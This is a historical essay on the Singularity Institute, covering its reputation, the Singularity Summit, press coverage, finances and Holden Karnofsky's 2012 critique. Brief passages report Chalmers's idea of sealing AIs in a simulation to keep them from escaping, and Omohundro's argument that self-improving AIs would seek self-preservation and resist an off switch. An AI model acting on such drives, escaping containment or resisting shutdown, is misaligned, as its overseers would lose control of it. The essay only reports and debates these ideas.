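The argument's main flaw is that it infers whether a belief is true from why people hold it. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance of an intelligence explosion this century, and then learn that a clever engineer believes in it. If such engineers are four times as likely to believe it when it is true as when it is false, your estimate should rise to about 31%. If you then discover that this engineer is terrified of dying and would have believed it either way, the engineer's belief is no longer evidence, and your estimate should return to 10%. It should not fall below 10%, because your other reasons for and against an intelligence explosion have not changed.

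Most outsiders, though, had little evidence beyond the opinions of clever people. A donor who could not judge arguments about self-improving software had some reason to discount the enthusiasts' confidence. AI researchers had less excuse for doing so, because they could examine the arguments.

A critic could make a stronger argument from the record of past predictions than from believers' wishes. People have often predicted that the human condition was about to change completely, and so far they have been wrong. That is a reason to start with a low probability, whatever anyone's motives, but how low depends on which predictions one counts. Predictions of the Second Coming have a terrible record, but technically trained people have done much better at predicting that a certain kind of machine is possible, even if they often get the dates wrong. The institute's claim resembles both kinds of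 prediction in some ways.

### Hope and fear

The argument that believers are engaged in wishful thinking also fits Kurzweil better than it fits the institute. Someone who badly wants to live forever has a motive to believe that uploading will arrive by the 2040s, but a less obvious motive to believe that the first superintelligent machine will probably kill everyone, which was roughly the institute's message by 2012.

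In The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel contrasted Kurzweil's view of the Singularity with Vinge's. Kurzweil, he said, saw a "kinder, gentler singularity", a future much like the present but without disease or scarcity, whereas Vinge thought the outcome would be unpredictable once a machine became ten times as smart as people. Goertzel leaned towards Vinge's view and thought Kurzweil and others underplayed the uncertainty.

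The critic can reply that religions frighten people as well as comfort them. Many Christians expect terrible suffering before the kingdom comes and believe the unsaved will suffer forever. The institute also offered a kind of salvation, since it thought a Friendly AI could do enormous good. And someone who works for a tiny organization that might save the world gets a flattering sense of their own importance, which is a kind of wish fulfillment.

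The reply has some force as psychology, and institute staff would have been wise to ask themselves whether they enjoyed feeling important. But the same reasoning would discredit sound warnings. People who warned about nuclear war or pandemics also described a coming disaster, asked for support, and felt that their work mattered.

### Do people predict AI within their own lifetimes?

One testable part of the argument is the complaint about timing. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, had said that people who predict a utopia always expect it to arrive before they die. He called this the Maes–Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had both noticed it. If he was right, each forecaster's date should fall shortly before their likely death, so forecasters of different ages should give different dates.

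Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and Kaj Sotala, of the Singularity Institute, checked this in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They used 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950, that the Singularity Institute had assembled. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. Where they could find out a forecaster's age, they compared the predicted date with when that person could expect to die, assuming a life of about 80 years.

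They found no sign of the law. The predicted dates for AI were widely scattered relative to the forecasters' expected deaths, rather than clustered just before them. But more than a third of the forecasters put AI between 16 and 25 years away, which is close enough to make their work seem urgent and far enough away that few people will remember the forecast if it fails.

This is useful evidence against the charge that AI forecasters in general choose dates early enough for them to live forever. It is weaker evidence about singularitarians in particular, because the collection mixed them with AI researchers and other commentators who had no interest in uploading. The predictions were also just those the institute's helpers had found, and one of the two analysts worked at the institute.

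The paper also contained an error. It reported that experts' timelines looked no different from non-experts', but in 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts of AI, pointed out that the published dataset had no column separating the two groups. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each forecaster had arrived at a prediction, for example by appealing to expert authority. Both agreed that the finding rested on a mistake. The lifetime test did not use that column, so its result stands, though the error makes it slightly less credible.

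### What scholars of religion found

Robert Geraci worked out the religious comparison in far more detail than any journalist, in a 2008 article and a 2010 book both called *Apocalyptic AI*. He started from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writings, in which good people suffer in a world under the power of evil. In these writings, God will soon defeat that evil and create a perfect new kingdom, where the saved will live forever in glorified bodies. The outcome is certain because all of it is part of God's plan.

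Geraci found much the same story in popular books about AI, mainly two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and two by Kurzweil. In these books, human bodies, with their ignorance and decay, take the place of the fallen world. Minds uploaded into machines take the place of glorified bodies, and technological evolution takes the place of God in guaranteeing the outcome. The comparison fits those books closely but fits the institute much less well, because the institute thought disaster was likely unless people did difficult research in time, and it could not guarantee that they would.

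Some transhumanists accepted the comparison with religion. Hughes (2012), who ran the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a transhumanist think tank, listed "millennialism" and "End Times" among the keywords of an article on the movement in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science. He traced the wish for a radically better life back to the first hominids capable of abstract thought, and medicine was one of the results. This undercuts the argument from wishes, since people developed medicine to avoid illness and death, and some of it works.

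Geraci's account does not cover people who were mainly afraid of AI. The British anthropologist Beth Singler later did fieldwork among transhumanists and groups concerned with superintelligence, and in *Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism* (2019) she treated their dread as a counterpart of their hope. So scholars can also use religious terms to describe an institute that warns of catastrophe. But Singler was studying how people feel and talk about the end of the world, which does not settle whether the danger is real.

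### Religious habits among the supporters

Religion also involves what people do together. In this respect the comparison partly fit the institute's own supporters, and a few of them admitted it.

One supporter pointed to a Facebook group called Singularity 2045, which asked members to send "SINGULARITY MESSAGES" to friends or strangers on the first day of every month, at 20:45 or earlier. A sample message promised a nanobot revolution and a technological utopia. The group held that raising awareness would make the Singularity happen sooner, and set 2045 as the deadline. Its administrators included Michael Anissimov, who worked for the institute, and Aubrey de Grey, a well-known researcher on ageing. The supporter hoped that both men had only joined for publicity and that somebody had then given them the role. Another supporter was more bothered by people who said "The Singularity is my retirement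 plan" and used it as an excuse for doing little with their lives.

Tomorrow Makers' *A Singularity in Our Future* (2012) is a personal account of a gathering that may or may not have been one of the institute's. It reads much as a Christian convert's account of a revival meeting might. The writer felt "significant changes in my beingness" while listening to the speakers, compared the experience to floating in an isolation tank, and for the first time felt part of "the Singularity movement". When a speaker mentioned a website for volunteers, the writer found that the only job for someone without technical expertise was to "spread the word in a responsible manner".

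TechNewsWorld reported that the economist James Miller told the audience at the 2008 conference that it was hard to see why a rational believer would attend, since anyone who died on the way would miss utopia. His joke depends on the same wish to survive until the Singularity that the editorial had mocked a few months earlier. But a group that jokes about its own hope of utopia is probably not a cult, and the Facebook group and the retirement plans are evidence about some of the people the word "singularity" attracted, rather than about the institute's research.

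## The Singularity Summit and the transhumanist scene

Most people don't have time to read an unfamiliar organization's work before deciding whether to take it seriously, so they judge it by who speaks at, pays for and attends its events. This shortcut usually works, because organizers tend to invite speakers they agree with, and people who pay to hear the same speakers tend to share some beliefs.

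The shortcut works badly when an organization invites people it disagrees with, as the institute did at its Singularity Summit. Someone who helped market the first Summit recalled in a post on We Blog the World that its founders wanted a venue for scientists, enthusiasts and skeptics, and hoped to raise public awareness of radical technologies in general. The institute presented its narrow message about self-improving AI at a very broad conference.

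### One year's programme

The 2009 Summit took place in New York on 3 and 4 October. *Singularity Summit 2009*, a digest by Andy Ross, lists 29 talks and conversations. The table sorts them by title and, where reporters described a talk, by what the speaker said.

| Subject | Items | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks from advanced AI | 3 | 10% | Shaping the intelligence explosion; cognitive biases and giant risks |
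| Other AI | 5 | 17% | Theory of intelligent agents; self-driving cars |
| Life extension and uploading | 4 | 14% | Breeding for longevity; copying brains into software |
| The Singularity and technology trends in general | 6 | 21% | Exponential growth of information technology; macroeconomics |
| Everything else | 11 | 38% | Quantum computing; DNA; how society identifies experts |

Anna Salamon and Yudkowsky, both on the institute's staff, gave two of the three talks on AI risk. David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher of mind, gave the third. He proposed evolving AIs inside a sealed simulation, so that their makers could control what went in and stop the AIs from noticing them too early and escaping.

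Some of the sorting is debatable. Ben Goertzel spoke about "beneficial" AI, Salamon gave a second talk on the value of knowing what matters, and Gary Drescher discussed choice and cooperation. Counting all three as AI risk would double that topic's share to about a fifth. Brain emulation could also be classed as AI, but Randal Koene argued for it at the Summit partly as a way to escape disease and fatal accidents.

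On the stricter count, a visitor who heard five of the 29 items, chosen at random, had about a 55% chance of missing all three talks on AI risk. The skeptical writer covering the event for The New Atlantis skipped the first few talks of the second day because they were "pretty peripheral to the Singularity". But the same writer thought Chalmers had given "far and away the best talk" of the first day, and that talk was one of the closest to the institute's concerns.

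The share of talks about AI risk varied from year to year. MIRI's list of all the talks includes at least four from 2007 on how advanced AI might behave or what values it should have. Judging by their titles, none of the 15 talks in 2008 was clearly about losing control of AI. One of the 24 talks in 2011 was, Yudkowsky's on open problems in Friendly AI, as was one of the 17 in 2012, Muehlhauser's. The 2011 audience could also hear a Russian speaker present a project called "Immortality 2045". Counting titles understates how much AI risk was discussed, since speakers could bring it up in any talk. At the 2009 Summit, the investor Peter Thiel asked the audience to vote on which of seven scenarios worried them most. The first was robots killing everyone, and the last was the singularity taking too long to happen.

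### What reporters saw

The first Summit, in 2006, was free, and the San Francisco Chronicle called it a "Bay Area coming-out party for the tech-inspired philosophy called transhumanism". This fit some of the speakers. Max More had led the Extropians, an early transhumanist group, and Nick Bostrom had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. But the environmental writer Bill McKibben and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter also spoke, and neither was a transhumanist. The Chronicle's preview did include the institute's message, opening with machines that outsmart their creators and quoting Yudkowsky's warning that the result could be "very, very bad if we get it wrong".

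The fullest account of the institute's thinking came the next year. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, reported for the libertarian magazine Reason on about 600 people meeting in San Francisco. He explained that the institute's main goal was to make sure any smarter-than-human AI would be friendly to humans. He then went through several of the arguments:

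- Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, expected self-improving AIs to seek efficiency, self-preservation, resources and creativity. An AI that always wanted more resources could become a dangerous competitor to people.
- J. Storrs Hall, who wrote about machine ethics, thought that fixed moral rules would fail, and asked how the Code of Hammurabi would have handled the Enron scandal. He wanted AIs to have something like a conscience.
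- Yudkowsky asked what values the ancient Greeks would have given an AI. Such a machine would surely have vetoed a civilization that outlawed slavery and gave women rights.

Bailey concluded that everyone should hope for and support the institute's efforts to build a friendly AI first. AP's report on the same weekend, *Techies Ponder Computers Smarter Than Us* (2007), also opened with machines overtaking their makers. Speakers had discussed the institute's subject for much of the weekend, and these reporters wrote about it.

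Two years later the coverage was more mixed. Myers (2009) reported in *Machine Intelligence*, the Forbes article on the New York Summit, that more than 800 people had paid $498 for a weekend ticket and greeted Kurzweil with "wild applause". Forbes linked the article to a set of pictures titled "The Transhumanists Arrive". Myers named the institute as the organizer and quoted its president, Michael Vassar, who said that people after the Singularity would be as powerless as jellyfish are today. But she did not explain that the institute was trying to prevent a disaster, and she told readers more about Kurzweil's hopes for brain implants.

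Myers also interviewed Ariel Rabkin, a computer science PhD student at Berkeley who had not attended. Rabkin doubted that many technical people took the Singularity seriously, and said nobody he worked with had ever mentioned it: "We don't think about it." He objected that human-level AI was very hard to achieve and a long way off. The institute could have replied that it claimed no particular date, but a conference with Kurzweil as its star gave people like Rabkin little reason to listen.

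Two students writing for the Yale Daily News saw hackers in leather jackets, "tech hippies" in yoga pants and businessmen selling their wares. They called Kurzweil "the father of the Singularity" and described his diet, his vitamins and his plan to have his body frozen if he died too soon, but never mentioned the institute. A Scientific American article called the Singularity "a peculiar movement" and named Kurzweil as the institute's "director". He had a seat on the board, but most readers would have taken "director" to mean that he ran the institute.

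Some reporters did explain the institute's views in 2009. The press extracts in *Singularity Summit 2009* include another report by Bailey, again explaining why the institute existed, and one in Popular Science that followed Salamon's argument that people could end up competing with AIs for resources. Reporters could learn what the institute thought, but only if they looked beyond the most colorful people at the event.

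A 2012 Mic article conveyed the institute's warning about AI but emphasized immortality. It reported that Muehlhauser, speaking for the institute, thought AI was unlikely to suit humanity's goals unless people did the necessary work. But it opened by saying that, according to the speakers, humanity's "inevitable future" was one in which everyone lives forever. The headline was also about immortality, which was always going to attract more attention than a mathematical research programme. In the article's most moving scene, a man in his sixties asked Kurzweil, with a faltering voice, whether the two of them would "make it". The reporter took a moment to realize that they were talking about never dying.

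Mic reported that men heavily outnumbered women in the audience, and that the largest group was white men aged 20 to 40 with some technical background. A post in The New Atlantis about a later transhumanist conference remarked on the "lone" woman who had spoken at the previous Summit.

Reporters also noticed Thiel's patronage. He had given the institute more than $100,000 by 2009, and he lent his San Francisco apartment for a reception before the 2010 Summit. There Vassar, the institute's president, told The Independent that in the future either robots would kill you and all the people you love, or "you are going to live forever". The first possibility was the institute's argument, but the second was exactly what it needed reporters to stop associating with it.

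Famous speakers probably improved the institute's reputation by the same mechanism that had damaged it, but by less than the programme suggests, because several of them did not endorse the singularity idea. The Independent quoted Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who co-founded the AI company DeepMind that year, as saying that he was not a singularitarian and found the idea "a bit Californian". Max More wasn't a singularitarian either, because he thought the singularity view relied on a single method of forecasting. The psychologist Steven Pinker had said in 2008 that there was "not the slightest reason" to believe in the singularity. He spoke in 2012 about the decline of violence, and Mic noticed that he never mentioned the singularity. Kurzweil, who spoke next, used Pinker's findings as further support for his own forecasts.

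### The institute among the transhumanists

In a 2012 article on transhumanism, James Hughes explained where the singularitarians came from. The Extropians gathered around More in southern California in the late 1980s. They combined hopes for very long lives and uploaded minds with anarcho-capitalism, the belief that markets could replace the state. A decade later, Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which was more academic, more politically mixed and less excited about an imminent break with history. It also had a branding problem and became Humanity+ in 2009.

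Hughes argued that when mainstream transhumanists gave up the apocalyptic message, they left room for what he called a "millennialist spinoff sect", the singularitarians. Most singularitarians expected a singularity by 2050, but only a minority of transhumanists did. He called the institute the largest singularitarian organization and dismissed as "magical thinking" its plan to build a Friendly AI that would protect humanity.

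Hughes also wrote that in 2009 libertarians and singularitarians campaigned to take over the association's board and pushed out the left, and that Thiel's money then helped them dominate the movement. As a leader of the left-wing transhumanists, Hughes was on the losing side, so his account is not neutral. He also wrongly described Yudkowsky as the institute's head when Muehlhauser was running it.

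Still, Hughes had spoken at the 2007 Summit and understood that the institute was worried about dangerous AI, but he classified it by its movement and its main donor anyway. So the institute's associations affected its reputation even among people who already knew its argument, although Hughes had a political reason to emphasize the connection.

According to Hughes, a loose alliance of anarchist groups that claimed responsibility for attacks on scientists and nanotechnology laboratories published a manifesto in 2011 listing the institute among dozens of targets, along with Thiel and Aubrey de Grey, who researches ageing. The institute was not trying to win these groups over, but they too treated as a single movement what the institute saw as several.

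The institute did little to separate itself from the transhumanists. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) promised more articles for the websites of Humanity+ and Kurzweil. In his introduction to the plan, Vassar referred to "the growing Singularity movement" and cited the high standing of its ideas in Silicon Valley. As late as December 2012, two of the institute's staff were due to speak at a Humanity+ conference. One of them, media director Michael Anissimov, was to speak on "The Media Performance of Transhumanism". In his abstract, which appears in MIRI's *November 2012 Newsletter* (2012), he asked what "our greatest successes" had been and how "we and our organizations" could become better at dealing with the media, which implied that the institute was a transhumanist organization.

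### What the Summit earned

A supporter who went through the institute's tax filings in 2011 found that the 2007 Summit cost $101,577 and that the institute began charging registration fees and taking sponsors in 2008. Costs rose each year, but so did income, and in 2010 the Summit brought in more than it cost.

In February 2011 the Singularity Institute told the charity evaluator GiveWell that the Summit was "(slightly) revenue-positive", according to GiveWell's published notes of the conversation (GiveWell 2011). The institute was then spending around $500,000 a year in total. That August it wrote that the Summit, which by then attracted about 1,000 people, was "beginning to yield a profit".

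If all 800 people at the 2009 Summit had paid the full $498, the institute would have collected about $400,000. It must have received less, since speakers and guests rarely pay, but even half of that would have been a large sum for an organization of its size. The institute spent nearly all of the ticket money on running the conference.

Big donors mattered far more than the Summit's surplus. In 2007 three people, including Thiel, gave a total of $323,000, more than three times what that year's Summit cost. The conference could plausibly have helped to find or keep such donors, and even one would have been worth more than its profits, though Thiel at least was already a founder of the Summit. The conference also made cash harder to manage. The plan mentioned "cash-flow pinches" from paying staff and renting event spaces, and in the summer of 2011 the institute asked supporters for donations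 partly to fund the next Summit.

These figures don't account for staff time. GiveWell listed only four full-time employees in early 2011, on salaries from $36,000 to $80,000. In MIRI's November 2012 newsletter, Muehlhauser called the Summit "a tremendous amount of work each year" and joked about falling into a coma afterwards to make up for weeks of lost sleep. A small surplus looks less attractive if people the institute had hired to work on AI spent several weeks earning it.

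### Whom the name attracted

One clear advantage of the strange name was that it drew people who were comfortable with strange ideas. Someone too embarrassed to attend a "Singularity Summit" might also be unwilling to work on a problem most of their colleagues thought was silly. Two London hedge-fund managers told Myers in 2009 that they had flown in for the weekend because the Singularity was vital to their long-term investments. A blogger who attended the year before predicted in *The singularity will go mainstream* (2008) that a business plan without a section on the singularity would soon look incompetent. The prediction was far too optimistic, but it shows how strongly one day at the Summit could influence a receptive visitor.

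The Summit also brought the institute some useful work. The Singularity Institute named Chalmers, Omohundro and the economist James Miller as speakers who had gone on to produce important work on its subject. Chalmers published a long paper on the singularity the year after his talk. Three is a respectable number for a field with very few people, but a small one for well over a hundred talks. In its plan, the institute claimed only that the Summit "sometimes" brought in top researchers.

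LessWrong was probably the better way to recruit people. The plan reported that the blog had over 100,000 unique visitors a month, and called the rationality community around it "a critical source of funding and talent". The community also interested GiveWell, a charity evaluator. In June 2010 the GiveWell Blog said that its author knew of the institute's cause only from LessWrong, the related blog *Overcoming Bias* and a conversation with Vassar. The author was interested partly because so many people in the community thought critically about how to do as much good as possible. LessWrong discussed plenty of strange ideas, but it did not have "singularity" in its name. That weakens the case for the institute's old name, since the institute could find unusual people by publishing unusual arguments, without putting off cautious people.

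The institute also increasingly needed cautious people. Louie Helm, the second staff member due to speak to Humanity+ in December 2012, said in his abstract that the audience had probably come to their views by reading informal arguments "scattered across the internet" for months. He argued that experts in other fields would not do that, so the institute's side had to write up its best ideas in standard academic style. The institute's name appealed to people who would read blogs for months, but it was little help in reaching a mathematician who might spend only an hour on the subject.

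### Did the Summit help the cause?

The supporter who studied the tax filings had no doubt that it did. He argued that each round of press coverage made the ideas less shocking, and that experts who were interested in AI risk but afraid of looking foolish would then be more willing to work on it. He thought losing the Summit would hurt the chances of a safe future.

This argument is weak because the coverage was not mostly about AI risk. The Mic article made readers more used to the idea of living forever, which would not have reassured an AI researcher worried about looking foolish.

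In Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford*, written after the first Summit, a life-extension campaigner instead recommended taking the most extreme position that the facts could support and announcing it "with great fanfare", because this would make less extreme positions seem reasonable. The tactic may work for a movement, but it harms whoever takes the extreme position. If the Singularity Institute looked outrageous, a professor's cautious paper on AI safety could seem more respectable, but the professor would be no keener to work at the Institute.

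By the end of 2012 there were doubts inside the institute as well. In his abstract, Anissimov asked, among other questions, "Is more media exposure always better?" The newsletter that carried the abstract also included a note to "stay tuned" for news of the next Summit. A month later, readers learned that the institute had sold the Summit.

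## Doubts about the institute that a new name could not remove

A better name could get more people to look at the institute's work, but this would help only if some of them liked what they found. The best-documented examination by an outsider is that of Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Between 2010 and 2012 he interviewed the institute's staff, watched speakers at its Summits, read most of Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality, and argued by email with one of its donors. He concluded that withholding money from the institute would probably do more for its mission than donating.

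### A sympathetic outsider

In June 2010, after several questions from readers about the institute, Karnofsky wrote on the GiveWell Blog that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was "a shame that many laugh off such discussion". But he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors. In the comments that August, he wrote that most people who did not support such charities seemed too dismissive, but that it bothered him that the supporters' arguments would have sounded equally good whatever the facts about the world, the proposals or the people involved.

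Some readers thought the stakes were high enough to outweigh such doubts. One of them, Nick Beckstead, estimated that cutting the risk of human extinction by 1% would save 70 million lives on average, counting only people already alive. An effort with a one in 10 million chance of achieving that would therefore save an average of seven lives. Karnofsky replied that he would pay to avert a one in a billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the number. He had no number he could trust for the institute's chance of success, and he thought it would be foolish to donate merely because he could not justify a low enough estimate. He compared this to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger gets your money by promising an absurdly large reward.

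The institute's staff agreed with Karnofsky and said they did not use this argument themselves. But he later recalled that most of the supporters he met had relied on it (Karnofsky, 2016). Since he rejected it, he had to judge whether the institute was any good at its work.

When Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray and other staff in February 2011, he told them he accepted many of their most controversial views, including that a badly designed AI could threaten human survival. He knew little about AI research, so he had looked at how better-informed people reacted. The famous ones mostly seemed to ignore the institute's arguments. The people he knew personally and thought best able to judge the arguments disagreed with them for much the same reasons he did.

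The staff named two impressive supporters, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas and had not found one.

Karnofsky also wanted to see achievements, because he thought people with rare insight into AI should be able to produce something useful along the way, such as better speech recognition or translation software. The staff answered that they were trying to publish in academic journals and had often changed direction, as when Yudkowsky started a programming language called Flare and then decided it was the wrong problem to work on. They were wary of commercial products because knowledge that helped people build general AI could help someone build a dangerous one first. This was consistent with their beliefs, but it left outsiders little to check. The staff accepted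 that Karnofsky's caution was fair for an outsider.

He put similar doubts to Tallinn that May. In their edited exchange, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) disagreed about whether anyone could usefully work on AI safety so early. Karnofsky said it was "a bit like trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use". Tallinn put the chance of people dying in an AI disaster at 10% or more, and compared himself to someone with a terminal disease, for whom doing nothing is worse than starting too early. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call and worried that "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were such vague ideas that they might not apply to whatever people eventually built.

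When Karnofsky asked about the team's lack of technical credentials, Tallinn said that he had programmed computers for most of his life and could vouch for the team members' intelligence. Tallinn was a capable engineer and his recommendation was sincere, but Karnofsky had been asking for evidence of what the team had accomplished.

### The objections to the argument

Karnofsky (2012) posted his full critique in May 2012, only on LessWrong, because he believed everyone interested would see it there. He made three objections to the institute's case for its work. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had both published replies by September.

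Karnofsky objected that Friendly AI would probably fail even if the institute did its work well. He imagined that it had a formal argument for an AI's safety, which 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%, though he admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. The programmers might have chosen the wrong values or translated them badly into mathematics, or the AI might have a mistaken picture of the world. By the institute's own arguments, one small error could be fatal, and nobody would have tested the theory by experiment first. Muehlhauser agreed that the task was extremely hard, and said the institute had spent much of its effort trying to convince people of this.

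Karnofsky's second objection, which grew out of his emails with Tallinn, was that the institute had ignored a safer kind of AI. Google Maps compares possible routes and shows you the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky called software like this a "tool", as opposed to an "agent", which carries out the action it calculates would best achieve a goal. He thought a very advanced AI could also work as a tool, and could help people work out how to build a safe agent. He had found almost nothing by the institute about this possibility.

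Tallinn had already objected that someone could connect the tool to a simple program that repeatedly asked it for the best next step and then took that step. Yudkowsky replied that the world would need AI safety experts whichever kind of AI people built, because a powerful search for plans can find harmful ones and calling the program a tool does not make the mathematics much easier. Muehlhauser added that even if the first six teams built only tools, a seventh could build an agent.

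Karnofsky answered this as well, arguing that a team reckless enough to release an agent to gain power would hardly slow down to apply the institute's theory. This is a good reply about reckless teams, but it does not cover a team that wrongly believes its agent is safe. A system administrator who read the critique also described routinely turning tools into agents. Once a program gave reliable answers, the administrator let it act on them with as little human input as possible. AI companies later did much the same with chatbots, so Tallinn and Muehlhauser were right that people would turn useful tools into agents.

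Karnofsky also objected that the institute's scenario required too many things to happen in a particular way. If specialized programs kept improving gradually, people might have much better ways of thinking about AI by the time general AI arrived, and theories from 2012 would be useless. He thought there was more than a 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant, unimportant or close to nonsense. Muehlhauser replied that the institute wanted to build a team of experts who would notice when a line of research had become obsolete, rather than rely entirely on one theory.

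### The objections to the organization

Karnofsky opened the critique with a comment from Muehlhauser, who had read a draft. Muehlhauser wrote that the complaints were "either correct (especially re: past organizational competence)" or mistaken but never clearly answered in the institute's writing. Karnofsky counted this admission significantly in the institute's favor.

He first criticized the institute's writing. Raising awareness of AI risk was one of its main goals, and it had published an enormous amount, yet he had never seen a clear response to any of his three objections. Muehlhauser agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague, and said that writing out hundreds of them carefully took more staff time than the institute could spare.

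Karnofsky also thought that claims this important, if well argued, should have won more impressive endorsements. Supporters had pointed him to Thiel and Kurzweil, but he knew of no statement by either man agreeing with the institute's specific views. He had watched both speak and suspected they disagreed with it. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to think that transparency and strong institutions would make AI safe. Muehlhauser largely conceded the point and said that, as far as he knew, the institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements.

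The institute had few ways of finding out whether it was succeeding. Karnofsky found its goals either basic, such as designing a new website, or vague, such as publishing more papers. Muehlhauser answered that quick feedback is hard to get when the subject is what may happen in thirty years. This is true, and it is why Karnofsky had already asked for achievements outside the long-term forecasts.

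Karnofsky was more worried that the staff and their supporters seemed to consider themselves unusually rational without good evidence. When others rejected their arguments, they often seemed to blame those people's reasoning instead of re-examining their own. Muehlhauser thought the staff were more rational than most people, but admitted that they, himself included, had often overestimated how rational they were.

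Karnofsky also saw little connection between the institute's goals and how its staff spent their time, which seemed to be mostly on blog posts, rationality training and Yudkowsky's popular books. Muehlhauser replied that the institute had first had to build a movement, because a research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and enough gifted mathematicians who cared about the problem.

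The last complaint was about the theft of $118,803 from the institute in 2009, when its annual budget was $541,080. Karnofsky thought that losing more than a fifth of a year's budget showed a major failure in hiring, financial controls or both, and he had seen no satisfactory public explanation. By 2012 the institute had consolidated its bank accounts, and three or four people regularly checked them.

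Muehlhauser openly said that the institute had been badly run. When he became director and phoned its advisers, most said nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he couldn't run the organization himself, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either. One reader, who had seen several volunteer groups turn into professional charities, thought such problems were normal and that these groups often took years to do things that looked obvious afterwards.

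Many of the institute's own readers already shared Karnofsky's doubts. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, a LessWrong discussion, one reader wrote that complaints about the organization had been "bubbling beneath the surface" for some time. The same reader thought the institute's people were far more like philosophers than scientists. Another, who read the site mostly for cognitive science, had often heard there that donating to the institute was a good idea, and found Karnofsky very persuasive.

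The replies did not satisfy Karnofsky. He accepted that some of his objections were weaker if the institute's mission was to develop expertise on AI risk in general. But he argued that a broad mission gives donors fewer specific results to check, so they need more confidence that the team is exceptional.

### Did the name matter to Karnofsky?

None of the nine objections concerns the name. Karnofsky used it throughout without comment, and he mentioned Kurzweil only as a supposed endorser. He suspected that Thiel and Kurzweil supported the institute because of the Singularity Summit, or to encourage interest in ambitious technology. If so, the conference had brought the institute famous supporters whose support was weak evidence for its argument.

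In reply to the objection about an overly specific scenario, Muehlhauser said that many people thought the institute's case depended on a very sudden intelligence explosion. He found this understandable: "After all, we call ourselves the 'Singularity Institute'". He argued that the case needed only four claims: that machines will eventually do most tasks, that they won't necessarily do what people want, that there are ways to improve the odds, and that people should start on them now.

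The name probably contributed to one misunderstanding, though not by itself. Muehlhauser admitted that Yudkowsky had spent a lot of time arguing for a sudden intelligence explosion and that the institute's research summary presented the risk in terms of self-improving machines. A reader of that summary would have got the same impression whatever the institute was called.

Karnofsky's critique can't show how many other people the name put off, because he was unusually willing to examine the institute. His readers' questions gave him a reason to investigate that most AI researchers lacked, and he offered to read up to 50,000 words of official replies.

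### Looking and being persuaded

It helps to separate two steps. Researchers first decide whether to look at the institute's work, and those who look then decide whether they find it persuasive. The number persuaded is

number of researchers × share who look × share of those who are persuaded

If 20 of 100 researchers look at the institute's work and it persuades 10% of those 20, the institute gains two supporters. The figures here and in the table are invented.

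| Change | Researchers who look | Share of those persuaded | Persuaded | Unpersuaded after looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10% | 2 | 18 |
| Better name | 40 | 10% | 4 | 36 |
| Better work | 20 | 20% | 4 | 16 |
| Both | 40 | 20% | 8 | 32 |

A name mainly affects how many people look at an organization's work. If two people are currently persuaded, doubling the share who look raises that to four, and also doubling the share of those who are persuaded raises it to eight. A new name therefore helps an organization more if it has also improved its work.

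A new name alone also doubles the number of researchers who look into the institute and are not persuaded, from 18 to 36. This could matter a good deal, because outsiders ask experts. Karnofsky had given weight to disagreement with the institute among well-informed people he knew. If the institute had attracted many more researchers before it could answer their objections clearly, it might have gained more informed critics than supporters.

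The gain could also be smaller than the one in the table. The extra 20 researchers would be people the old name had put off, who might be more cautious than the original 20. If the work persuaded only 5% of the extra 20, the total persuaded would rise from two to three.

The steps affect each other. The AI researcher who answered the institute's summary with a critique of Kurzweil may have read the summary less fairly because of the word "Singularity". Better work could also get more people to look at it, since researchers pay attention to what their colleagues recommend.

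### What AI researchers thought

In 2011 Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong contributor who had donated to the institute, began emailing experts to find out what academics thought about the risks of AI. His standard email, which appears in *Interview series on risks from AI*, said he was writing for LessWrong and did not mention the institute, and his standard questions did not use the word "singularity". His interviews therefore also give some idea of how researchers responded to the institute's concerns without its name attached.

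According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, Kruel interviewed 37 experts, and most of those who answered a question about whether human-level AI would cause human extinction seem to have found it implausible. But among those who gave full numerical answers, the median respondent gave such AI an even chance of arriving by 2035.

Kruel published several of the answers in *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*. Pei Wang, who was trying to build general-purpose AI, compared the demand for provably friendly AI to asking parents to prove that their children would be ethical before having them. He argued that an AI would learn from experience, so its design could not determine how it would behave. J. Storrs Hall called defining friendliness to the human race, much less proving it, a "pipe dream". Hall had certainly come across the institute's ideas, having spoken at its 2007 Summit, so a new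 name could have done little to change his mind.

William Uther, another AI researcher, thought the problem was worth a few people's time but not urgent, and that an off switch would usually deal with a dangerous machine. The institute's supporters would have replied with Omohundro's argument that such a machine would try to preserve itself. Uther either had not met this argument or did not find it convincing enough to mention. Some LessWrong readers complained that the experts had not thought about the problem properly. Another was tired of how uncharitable people were to the interviewees, who almost certainly knew more than their critics on technical questions.

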